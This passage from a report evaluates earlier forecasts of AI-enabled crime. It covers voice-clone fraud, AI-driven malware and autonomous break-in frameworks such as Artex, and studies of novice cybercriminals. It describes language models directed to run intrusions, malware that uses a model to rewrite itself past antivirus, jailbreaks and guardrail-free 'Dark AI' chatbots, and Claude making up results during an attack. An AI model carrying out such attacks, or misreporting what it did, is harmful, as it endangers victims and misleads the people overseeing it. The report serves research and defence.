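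Criminals can now buy these methods as products. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) reports on a talk by Eric Huber of TD Bank at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. He showed Editone, a program that drafts replies to scam victims and includes voice cloning. Another kit, ProKYC, forges pictures of a person holding an identity card and adds false location data. Huber stressed that a person still conducts the scam.

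### Whether people can tell the difference

Most people are poor at recognising fake voices, even when told to listen for them. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who correctly identified 73% of the fakes. Hearing examples first helped only slightly. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners thought a clone and a real recording were the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as AI-made only about 60% of the time.

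*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers. People's average accuracy was 62% for audio and 57% for video, but both margins of error included 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Bateman cites experiments in which a substantial minority of people believed a deepfake even after researchers had told them it was fake.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a fraud victim often knows the real voice well, which should make a bad clone easier to notice. But the victim also isn't expecting a fake and may be under pressure, which should make it harder. A Symantec researcher told the NZ Herald that some of the cloned voices would not have fooled a calm listener, and that thieves explained away the glitches by claiming to be in a lift or a car.

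Listening for fakes is of little use when they are rare, even for people who are fairly good at it. Suppose one call in 10,000 to a finance department is fake, and staff catch 73% of fakes but wrongly doubt 10% of genuine callers (the 10% is an invented figure). They would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 10,000 calls, and only about one alarm in 1,400 would be correct, so they would soon stop raising them. Calling back on a known number works however good the imitation is. In the NZ Herald's account of the 2019 fraud, contact with the real boss exposed the impostor. Hong Kong police also advise people to ask a caller to turn their head or answer a question, which a pre-recorded video cannot do.

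### Whether institutions were harder targets

The largest known thefts contradict the idea that impersonation would pay less well against institutions. Companies lost $35 million in 2020 and $25.6 million in 2024, far more than a fraudster could take from most families. Total losses look different. The FBI's AI-related figures for 2025 include the following:

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | Main victims |
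|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | Individuals |
| Business email | More than $30 million | Organisations |
| Romance | $19 million | Individuals |
| Family emergency | More than $5 million | Individuals |

Individuals lost far more than organisations in total, but excluding investment fraud, their losses were similar. The AI used in investment fraud may not have imitated a voice or a face.

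None of this shows which group is *easier* to fool, because that depends on the share of attempts that succeed, and nobody counts the attempts. The delegates' reasoning also has a gap, because a target can be harder to fool and still more profitable. Suppose one fraudster fools one parent in ten and takes $10,000 from each one fooled, an average of $1,000 per attempt. Another, who needs more preparation, bank accounts and accomplices, fools one finance department in 1,000 and takes $25 million, an average of $25,000 per attempt.

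The distinction between individuals and institutions is also somewhat unclear, because in both of the largest cases the thieves had to convince one employee who could send the money. If a company lets one employee make large payments based on a call, fooling the company is about as easy as fooling that employee.

### Ranking, timing and size

The UCL delegates ranked impersonation first, which looks reasonable so far, with eight years of their forecast period left. Few of the other crimes they ranked have led to documented single thefts of more than $25 million. But they defined impersonation very broadly, from calls to grandparents to fake videos of politicians, which made a high ranking easier to justify. The evidence on fraud alone would better support calling the crime serious and growing than ranking it worst of all.

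Brundage and colleagues predicted the timing of voice fraud well. The first reported case came 13 months after their paper, and the first that investigators attributed to cloning followed within a year. They predicted video fraud "perhaps eventually", with no deadline, and the Arup fraud only partly fulfilled that prediction because the fake officer could not converse. Forrester's prediction was years too early.

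Forrester's figure of $250 million may be too high even for 2025. The FBI categories that most clearly involve impersonation (business email, romance and family-emergency fraud) add up to about $54 million, and some of that involved AI-written text rather than a cloned voice or a faked face. Whether the total passes $250 million depends on unreported losses, losses in other countries and how much of the investment fraud relied on deepfakes. Bateman gave no figure, but he expected deepfakes to help skilled criminals with tailored schemes while most fraud continued by simpler means, and this has been more accurate than Forrester's number.

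## AI in malware and automated break-ins

Early forecasters expected AI to help criminals attack computers directly, as well as deceive people. They predicted that AI would help malware hide, that it would find flaws in software, and that it would carry out break-ins with little human help. By December 2026, governments were warning about a wave of automated break-ins, but the cleverly hidden malware in the forecasts had hardly appeared.

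### Malware that hides or changes itself

Antivirus programs once relied mainly on lists of known malware. By 2018 many also used machine learning to judge whether an unfamiliar file looked dangerous, and researchers had shown that attackers could use it too. Brundage and colleagues cited Hyrum Anderson's program for altering malware, which used reinforcement learning. The program was rewarded whenever a changed file got past a detector, so it learned which changes worked. Other researchers had disguised malicious PDF documents. These researchers all aimed to improve security, but Brundage and colleagues expected criminals and governments to try similar things as the methods spread.

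In August 2018 researchers at IBM presented DeepLocker, a proof of concept for malware that recognises its victim. Targeted malware normally contains a readable rule for identifying its target, such as a computer's name, so an analyst who finds a copy can learn what it was meant to attack. IBM's team encrypted the harmful part of the program and used a neural network that produced the correct key only when it recognised the target. An analyst with a copy of the file could not work out whom it was meant for or what it would do. In the demonstration, ransomware hidden in a video-conferencing program stayed inactive until the intended victim's face appeared on the webcam.

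IBM had not seen malware like DeepLocker in use but thought it was only a matter of time. The forecast had no deadline, so it could still come true, but no prominent criminal case has used the method in the eight years since. One likely reason is that DeepLocker suits spies better than ransomware gangs, which want as many paying victims as possible and gain little from a program that targets one person. Spies could also already do something similar without machine learning. Part of Gauss, malware that the security company Kaspersky found in 2012, was locked with a key derived from the settings of the intended computer.

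### Software flaws and the WannaLaugh story

Most software contains mistakes that let an outsider do things its makers never intended. Security researchers often look for these mistakes by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching what goes wrong. In one of their short stories, Brundage and colleagues imagined neural networks steering this search towards the most promising parts of a program.

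In the story, large companies and some Western governments use the method first, and their systems become safer. "After a year or two", organised crime groups in eastern Europe adopt it and release ransomware called WannaLaugh, which they keep updating to exploit dozens of newly found flaws. Up-to-date computers mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household devices do not. The ransomware infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay a €300 ransom. Defenders stop the outbreak by sending out code that attacks the infected machines, which ruins millions more of them.

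If 20 million people paid, the gang would take €6 billion. The name recalls WannaCry, a real outbreak in 2017 that infected a few hundred thousand computers. The story was hypothetical, so the absence of such a disaster doesn't make it a failed prediction. The delay of a year or two is more useful, because it is a guess about how far criminals lag behind defenders. In November 2024 Google announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers. By that guess, criminals would do the same between late 2025 and late 2026.

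In spring 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovered old flaws. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, thought that skilled people using AI had made large-scale exploitation more likely, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He did not report that criminals were already doing this. In November 2026 Google reported that it had found an AI framework that on its own turned flaws into working attacks on real victims, and that both state-backed groups and cybercriminals were adopting such systems, according to Arghire (2026), *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*.

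The guess looks good on timing, but WannaLaugh depended on new flaws in products that millions of people use, while the known attacks of autumn 2026 mostly exploited carelessness by particular organisations. An unknown flaw in a phone's operating system lets a gang into every phone that runs it until the manufacturer fixes it, whereas a password left in one company's website code lets the gang into that company. AI can find both. Criminals may also have used AI to find new flaws without anyone noticing, since a victim can't tell from the flaw whether a person or a program discovered it.

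### Attacks run by software

In 2016 the American military research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs attacked one another's systems while defending their own. The winning program then did poorly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues still expected quick improvement, and wrote that AI hacking tools might one day outperform people, "though perhaps not for some time".

The UCL delegates considered the same idea in 2019 under the name "learning-based cyber attacks". They imagined reinforcement learning that would probe many systems in parallel, find the weaknesses of each and then attack all the systems at once. They thought such attacks would be harmful and profitable but weren't sure criminals could carry them out, so they ranked the crime in the middle of their list.

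Their doubt was reasonable because they had reinforcement learning in mind. A reinforcement learning system learns almost from scratch and needs a very large number of attempts, most of which fail. That works in chess, where a computer can play millions of games against itself. But a company's network is hard to simulate, and thousands of clumsy attempts on the real one would probably alert its defenders before the system had learned much.

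In 2020, Buchanan and colleagues made the broader sceptical case that attackers' existing tools already automated much of the work. Those tools lacked judgement. A scanner records an unexpected error message and moves on, and a person has to decide what it means. The sceptics' argument implies that AI would matter to attackers once it could do that person's work more cheaply.

The known record up to the end of 2022 supports them. In early 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no AI-based attack, and in 2020 Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol found no malware that used AI. In December 2022, the security company WithSecure and two Finnish government agencies reported in *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* that criminals had used AI-made content to deceive people, but that nobody had observed AI directing an attack or controlling malware.

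WithSecure and the agencies also made one of the few forecasts with a date. They thought within five years attackers would probably have AI that could independently find weaknesses, plan and carry out attacks, and avoid detection. They expected well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, to develop it first and less skilled attackers to adopt it later.

### The first reported cases

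The NCSC (2024) said criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks, but that could refer to phishing as much as to break-ins. More specific evidence came in 2025.

Ordinary malware contains the commands it runs. In November 2025 Google described malware it called PROMPTSTEAL, which instead used an online language model to write commands and then ran them. Hackers working for Russian military intelligence had used it against Ukraine, and it was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. Google also found PROMPTFLUX, which used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would miss it. PROMPTFLUX comes closest to the malware that Brundage and colleagues had expected, but it was an unfinished experiment that could not yet break into anything.

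Malware of this kind stops working properly if the AI company closes the account it uses. Its messages to the AI service also leave a trace. Trend Micro searched for that trace in 2020. Its method was sound, but it searched five years too early.

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes the clearest early criminal case. An extortionist used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, against at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. Claude helped to search for weak points, collect login details, choose which data to steal and write the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. The extortionist threatened to publish the data rather than locking the victims' files. Anthropic could see what its customer had asked for, so the report is good evidence of how the attacks worked. The report didn't name the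 victims, so outsiders couldn't check how much harm they suffered.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its tools in September to automate break-ins at major companies and foreign governments, according to Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* (2025). The AI mapped the targets' systems, exploited flaws, moved through networks and analysed what it found, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The hackers tried about thirty targets and succeeded against a few. Claude sometimes made up results, such as login details that didn't work.

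Security specialists criticised this second report. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the withdrawn 80% figure for ransomware, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own networks. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than honest users did. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

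Beaumont's complaint was fair, and the 80–90% figure is still only Anthropic's estimate. Doubts that language models could do such work now look mistaken, because within about a year the FBI, the British government and several security companies had described similar attacks.

### Artex and the attacks of autumn 2026

Many of these attacks involve Artex, a free program for penetration testing, which means finding a system's weaknesses by breaking into it with the owner's permission. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer using the name "Autumn-27" released it in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it by August.

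Artex relies on a separate language model that the user chooses. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and Artex passes it to the model. The model proposes a step, agents carry it out, and the results go back to the model, which proposes the next one. Unlike a simple scanner, the system can change its approach in response to an error message. Users can connect it to Claude or OpenAI's models, but attackers have mostly chosen models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are cheap and show few safeguards against this use.

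According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, the fastest attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Thieves seeking money stole the personal data of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

The alert also described an attack through ConnectWise, a company that sells software for managing other firms' computers. In the original text, the FBI wrote that the attack had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' systems. A copy published six days later, in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), refers only to "attempted sign-ins". Attempted sign-ins may fail, so 2,250 is not a reliable count of successful break-ins.

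The developer withdrew Artex on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that 8,427 Artex control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the Chinese company ThreatBook withdrew the free version of its tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers misused it, but copies remain available. Brundage and colleagues predicted this problem well when they wrote that limiting the spread of new AI methods would probably be difficult.

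Chinese-speaking attackers used another framework, Cairn, to gain access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations they targeted (Zorz, 2026, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*). This isn't a general success rate, because the attackers may have targeted more than 19 organisations and may have picked easy ones. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that were probably in malicious use. A considerable number of other exposed panels appeared to belong to legitimate tests, so the number of exposed panels is a poor measure of crime.

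The European Commission, the EU's executive body, detected a cyberattack on 22 October. The attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). The Commission had itself taken several services offline as a precaution. It confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but didn't name it. An EU official told Politico that the tool was Artex, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). The EU had never before reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

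The Commission found no sign of a breach affecting its staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. It would not say who was responsible for the attack, how large it was or whether it had ended, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The attackers may have been criminals, spies or someone else.

On 24 November, the NCSC post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, most prominently involving the Artex framework, and the NCSC named five other frameworks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attacks took systems out of service, and others gave the attackers initial access that people or AI agents could use to continue the attack (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked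 Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

The latest official warning is the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), dated 5 December. (The US government now officially uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The FBI now treats Artex as one example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks, and says that campaigns since at least October have hit targets around the world, including governments and police forces. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

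The FBI issued its November alert just as outages hit Microsoft 365 and American air traffic, and large banks had problems a few days later. Stanton (2026) notes in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence had linked any of these problems to Artex by 17 November.

### How capable the attackers' AI was

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the agents used security tools a typical attacker could already get, and that the attacks produced a lot of suspicious activity that defenders could detect. Martin said that organisations could have prevented nearly all of the attacks by following standard security advice.

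The NCSC said the tools offered no new capability, but it also wrote that the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". These statements can both be true because each tool does what it did before, but an agent can run many of them faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply than a person. An agent can now find in minutes a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues described the central danger in much the same way, as larger and more frequent attacks by people with the same skill and resources.

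Agents are still unreliable at long tasks. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* that a review of 111 studies found that agents lose track of login details and routes through a network between the stages of an attack. They can make up for this by trying again. The security company TrustedSec argues in *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* that frameworks like Artex succeed through persistence and volume and don't need new methods.

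Persistence can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a break-in. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and the agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right. It completes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it gets three independent tries at every step, its chance per step rises to 99.2% and its chance of finishing to 92%. Real attempts are not independent, because every try will fail if the system has no suitable weakness. But persistence explains how an error-prone agent can succeed and why its attacks are noisy.

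Detecting a noisy attack helps defenders only if they react in time. The FBI warns that an attack may be over before staff can coordinate a response. It also describes a case where security software blocked an agent's attempts to reach the servers that controlled the victim's network, so ordinary defences can work at that speed. The FBI wants organisations to automatically disable stolen login details and isolate affected systems (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

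Brundage and colleagues forecast what would happen if nobody developed adequate defences. Defences against these attacks mostly existed, but many organisations had not put them in place. It is fairer to count an unused defence as inadequate, in which case the forecast was right. A strict reader could still call the forecast untested, because the defences had mostly been developed.

These limits may not last. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be harder to detect. According to the FBI, attackers already try to disguise their traffic by labelling it "authorized" or "security-scan". In early December, after its reassuring findings about known weaknesses, the NCSC published a post on the progress of the most advanced models, titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

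### Separating criminals from governments

The attackers in some of the best-documented cases worked for governments, so those cases are not evidence about crime for profit. State-backed hackers and profit-seeking criminals can also use the same tool. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. Amazon found groups linked to China using Artex to steal the access keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The thieves then used the stolen keys to run the search for more keys at the victims' expense. Another campaign used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

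| Case | Reported attacker | Evidence about crime for profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations using Claude, 2025 | Criminal | Yes |
| Malware that queried a language model in Ukraine, 2025 | Russian state | No |
| Espionage using Claude, September 2025 | Chinese state | No |
| Theft from South Korean financial institutions, 2026 | Unidentified, seeking money | Yes |
| Theft of AI access keys, 2026 | Groups linked to China | Probably |
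| ConnectWise, 2026 | Chinese state-backed hackers | No |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Unknown | Unclear |

WithSecure was partly right that governments would lead. The first known attackers to use malware that queried a language model worked for a state. But the extortion case that Anthropic reported came slightly before the espionage case it reported, and once Artex was free to download, criminals did not have to wait for anything to reach them from governments.

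Brundage and colleagues also predicted that AI would make attacks harder to attribute. Investigators can often identify Artex, whose name sometimes appears in the traffic. But because anyone can download the tool, identifying it tells them little about who used it. In its December notice, the FBI named no groups and announced no arrests.

### The technology that arrived

The forecasters were closer on what attackers would do than on how they would do it.

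| | What forecasters had in mind | What attackers used in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Systems that learn to attack by trial and error | General language models that direct ordinary security tools |
| Preparation | Collecting data and training a model | Describing a goal in words |
| Location of the AI | Often inside the malware | Usually on the attacker's computer or an online service |
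| Visibility | Hard to detect | Noisy |
| Weaknesses exploited | New ones, in the WannaLaugh story | Mostly known ones |

Reinforcement learning played a part, since AI companies use it to train their language models, but that training happens in the companies' data centres, long before an attack. Both the UCL delegates and Buchanan and colleagues had doubted that attackers could train such a system themselves. Attackers never had to, because companies trained general models for honest customers, and some of those models also turned out to be good at hacking.

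An AI agent can run the free scanners and other ordinary tools that once made AI unnecessary for attackers, replacing the person who used to run them. The sceptics' comparison of AI with existing tools is therefore no longer a reason for defenders to worry less. Buchanan and colleagues had compared machine learning with ordinary automation as if an attacker would choose one or the other.

### Timing and size

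Brundage and colleagues expected attacks using machine learning "soon". The first well-documented case of criminals using it to break in came seven and a half years after their paper, so their prediction was too early for this kind of attack. The delay was also longer than the five years within which they expected the technology to be plausible. Attackers may have experimented unseen before the first documented case, but nobody has shown that they did.

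The UCL delegates considered the period up to 2034, and the attacks they described arrived about halfway through it. It was reasonable in 2019 to doubt that the attacks were achievable, but it would be a mistake now. Attackers don't yet strike huge numbers of systems simultaneously, but they do run several adaptive attacks at once, which is most of what the delegates imagined.

The sceptics of 2020 were right for about five years. ChatGPT met their condition of easier access, but the extortion case came almost three years later. Automated break-ins also required models that could use tools and carry out tasks with many steps.

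WithSecure and the Finnish agencies predicted the timing best. Their five-year forecast runs until December 2027, and by 2026 attackers already had AI that could find weaknesses and carry out much of an attack. Their prediction about avoiding detection has not come true so far. They wrote in the month after ChatGPT's release, with far more evidence than anyone had in 2018.

Nobody seriously forecast how many break-ins AI would cause, and nobody has a good count now. The NCSC put no number on its "marked rise", and the FBI gave no total for incidents. The FBI's complaint figures for 2025 predate Artex, and Semperis's 84% figure for ransomware doesn't help establish how many break-ins AI has caused.

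Investigators have one advantage over people who study phishing, because agents behave in recognisable ways and many leave traces of their framework. That makes the rise since September more credible than most claims about AI crime, although some of it may reflect better detection after agencies published what to look for. The largest known theft of personal data in these attacks affected about 67,000 people, while the WannaLaugh story involved a few thousand times as many infected devices.

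## Whether AI let unskilled people commit cybercrime

Someone who knows nothing about hacking could, in principle, carry out an attack by giving an AI agent instructions in ordinary language. Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would enable more people to carry out attacks, and in 2020 Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol thought GPT-3 could have that effect. Neither group said how many newcomers to expect, or when.

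The prediction combines three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

- *Ability*: a beginner with AI can do more in a test than a beginner without it.
- *Entry*: more beginners actually take up cybercrime.
- *Catching up*: AI helps beginners more than experts, so the gap between them narrows.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, AI might teach beginners a great deal without leading many of them to commit crimes.

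### Beginners and experts in controlled tests

Some evidence on ability comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws. In an experiment with 24 novices and 24 experts, help from a language model raised the novices' rate of comprehension by about 98%, to the experts' level, but the experts gained little. The model's false statements and unhelpful suggestions also misled people. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) describes a similar effect in defence, where people with little experience of network data got much better at spotting intrusions when they worked with a language model.

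Both experiments tested a single skill on a predefined task. In a more realistic test, *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to break into a simulated company network, starting from one address and a list of what they were allowed to attack. They paired participants with similar experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model. They also ran the same AI agent once without a person. Each verified weakness earned one to eight points, depending on severity.

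| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | (one run) |
| Best score | 135 | 158 | (one run) |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

AI more than doubled the average score, at a usage cost of about $7.50 per person. It also made participants much more likely to get beyond the public-facing part of the network. But the participants all had practical experience. Yu and colleagues classed 26 of the 40 as having sustained or extensive experience, and even the two in the lowest category had done practical work of this kind.

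The agent's solo run is more relevant to beginners, because someone with no skill could also give the agent a goal and leave it to work. It beat the average score of experienced people without AI, but it never got into the internal network because it kept working on one website. When a participant's agent stalled on the same site, the participant sent it to a different one and got in. A beginner might not know when to do that. Another solo run might have gone further.

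*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live hacking contest in which autonomous AI agents came second overall, ahead of most human teams. If agents keep getting better at choosing their next step, it will matter less whether the user knows what to tell them.

The scores in Yu and colleagues' test are also weak evidence that AI helps weaker participants more than stronger ones. The median score was more than four times as high with AI, but the highest score came from someone without it. The evidence is weak because the best score in a group of 20 depends heavily on who is in the group. None of these experiments had complete beginners attack a realistic network with and without AI, which is the test most needed to check the forecast.

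### What forum users did with AI

Tests can't show whether people turn to crime. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for signs of this on public cybercrime forums, where many beginners start. They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels.

A keyword search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. The keywords included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", so not all of these threads were about AI. The researchers had a language model sort the threads, and it put only 2,603 of them (2.7%) in categories to do with AI-assisted coding or hacking.

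Hughes and his co-authors closely read the 2,603 threads, about a fifth of which turned out to be irrelevant, and another 600 that they drew at random from the whole set or from its topics. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random threads mattered because the model had mostly picked long conversations about coding, which gave a misleading picture of what forum users were doing. The researchers also found that the model was almost always wrong when it labelled a thread as an account of someone overcoming a barrier with AI, so its count of 106 such threads is not reliable evidence about the forecast.

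Forum users who could already program found AI useful. They broke a job into ordinary steps, asked the AI for each one and corrected its mistakes. For them, AI mostly replaced searching the web for error messages and copying other people's code. Many of their success stories came from legitimate jobs or hobbies.

Beginners got much less out of "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program to an AI and pays little attention to the code it writes. They often didn't know what to ask for, or which part to fix when the program failed. When one user posted instructions for disguising malware with DeepSeek, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a security analyst could finish a day's work in an hour.

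Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new flaw or meaningfully improve malware. To commit cybercrime, people still relied on ready-made scripts that others on the forums sold or gave away.

AI made more difference to schemes that need little hacking. Forum users used it to mass-produce blogs for advertising money, run social media bots and write to the targets of romance scams. These schemes seem easier for beginners, but most still took a lot of manual work, and profits fell as more people copied them. In a discussion of AI-generated influencers, one user bet that if 5,000 forum members copied the idea, 4,995 would fail.

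### Chatbots sold for crime

In 2023 sellers began to advertise chatbots made for criminals, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which Hughes and colleagues call "Dark AI". The sellers usually said they had removed a model's guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Many also claimed to have trained the model on hacking material. A product that did what the sellers claimed would have been ideal for a beginner.

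Forum users talked about Dark AI a lot, but mainly to ask for free access or to speculate about the future of crime. Those who tried it complained that it didn't produce usable code unless an expert guided it. People who said they had developed one widely reported product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They had built it on GPT-J, a small model that anyone could download.

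Some of these products worked to a limited extent. Hughes and colleagues cite research from 2023 by Zilong Lin and others, who tested services of this kind and got some basic malicious code from them. Lin's team examined 212 services and found only eight systems behind them, so the number of brands is a poor measure of how much technology was available.

Interest in Dark AI fell from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a mainstream model to ignore its guardrails. By the end of that year, working jailbreaks were hard to find and often lasted only days. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails have hindered beginners. This is plausible, because an experienced programmer can ask for an encryption routine without mentioning ransomware, while a beginner has to ask for the ransomware. But beginners can switch to whichever model refuses least. Forum users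 reported that DeepSeek had lighter guardrails, and Yu and colleagues chose a DeepSeek model for their test partly because it seldom refused.

### Why easier coding may not bring in newcomers

Hughes and colleagues explain their results mainly by the market in ready-made tools, which meant that a lack of coding skill had rarely stopped beginners. Successful criminals depended more on organisation, managing customers and turning stolen goods into money.

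Suppose that extortion requires working ransomware and a way to launder the ransom, and that a beginner has a 10% chance of managing the laundering. If a beginner writing ransomware unaided has a 2% chance of getting it to work, the overall chance of success is 0.2%. If AI raises the 2% to 60%, the overall chance rises to 6%. A test of writing malware would show the same thirtyfold improvement. But rented ransomware might work 90% of the time, which gives an overall chance of 9%, so a beginner who can rent ransomware would do better to rent it than to write it with AI.

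This argument is weaker for people who can't rent. Renting takes money, contacts and some trust in a seller who may be a fraud. A teenager with a chatbot needs none of these, at least until they have stolen money to move.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that newcomers learn crime from other people. They join forums for knowledge, company, status and a shared identity, and many of them resent posts written by AI. This helps to explain why forum members haven't replaced forums with chatbots. But it can't show that nobody uses a chatbot instead, because people who wanted only answers would have had little reason to join a forum.

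AI could also add offenders by putting skilled developers out of work. Forum users worried more about losing programming jobs from mid-2025, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs might push skilled developers into fraud, though they have no evidence yet that this has happened. These offenders would increase crime but would not support the forecast, which was about people who lacked skill.

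### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. The additional 77,395 threads cover about seven months, so matching threads seem to have appeared four times as fast as before. Growing interest in AI probably explains part of this increase, but the researchers may also have collected posts from more forums or older posts.

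Forum users probably began using Claude for coding on a large scale in January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. The evidence is less thorough than for the earlier years. A language model picked 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, and this method had exaggerated the amount of AI coding in the first sample. But the number of threads that named Claude also rose quickly in early 2026, which supports the finding.

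Agents mostly handled dull work such as maintenance and running bots. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful out of AI, and Hughes and colleagues concluded that only people with existing skills were using it effectively. They also noticed a new complaint from people who had finished a program with AI's help but couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues don't say how many of them were beginners, but the complaint suggests that for some users the difficulty had moved from making the software to earning from it, as we would expect if the argument about ready-made tools is right.

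These data end in the month when Artex appeared, so they can't show whether the attack frameworks of autumn 2026 brought in newcomers.

### Where AI came up on Dread

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied Dread, a Reddit-style forum on the anonymity network Tor. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, from February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, from acquiring technical skills to laundering the proceeds, and searched for 32 expressions related to AI.

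| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments that mention AI | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out fraud against banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering and cashing out | 5 | 0.04% |

Monthly mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but even in the hacking community AI came up in about 1% of posts and comments. Sundriyal and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they write that AI "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge. WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar products appeared 109 times in eight years.

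The researchers found only eight mentions of AI in the last two stages, partly because those communities are small, with 17,698 posts and comments between them. At the average rate for everything outside the hacking community, there would have been about 24 mentions. People there do seem to discuss AI less, but the difference is based on very few posts.

This pattern fits the view that AI helps more with code than with getting money out. It doesn't measure skill, because a mention of ChatGPT could come from a beginner, an expert or someone sharing a news story. Most accounts also posted too little to show how skilled their users were. Among the 91% of users who appeared in only one or two stages, the typical account posted twice and was active for less than a day. A beginner who asked one question and then got the rest from a chatbot would leave only that question on Dread.

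Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI has little use in the later stages, hasn't reached them yet, or doesn't come up in semi-public discussion. Their data also end in January 2026, before most of that year's growth in AI coding and the first reports of Artex.

### The jump after ChatGPT's release

Luu and Samuel expected generative AI to make it easier for people to become cybercriminals. They found jumps in reports of malicious internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams, but even if AI caused them, existing offenders may simply have attacked more often. It is also hard to infer the number of criminals from the number of addresses, since one criminal with a network of hijacked computers can use thousands.

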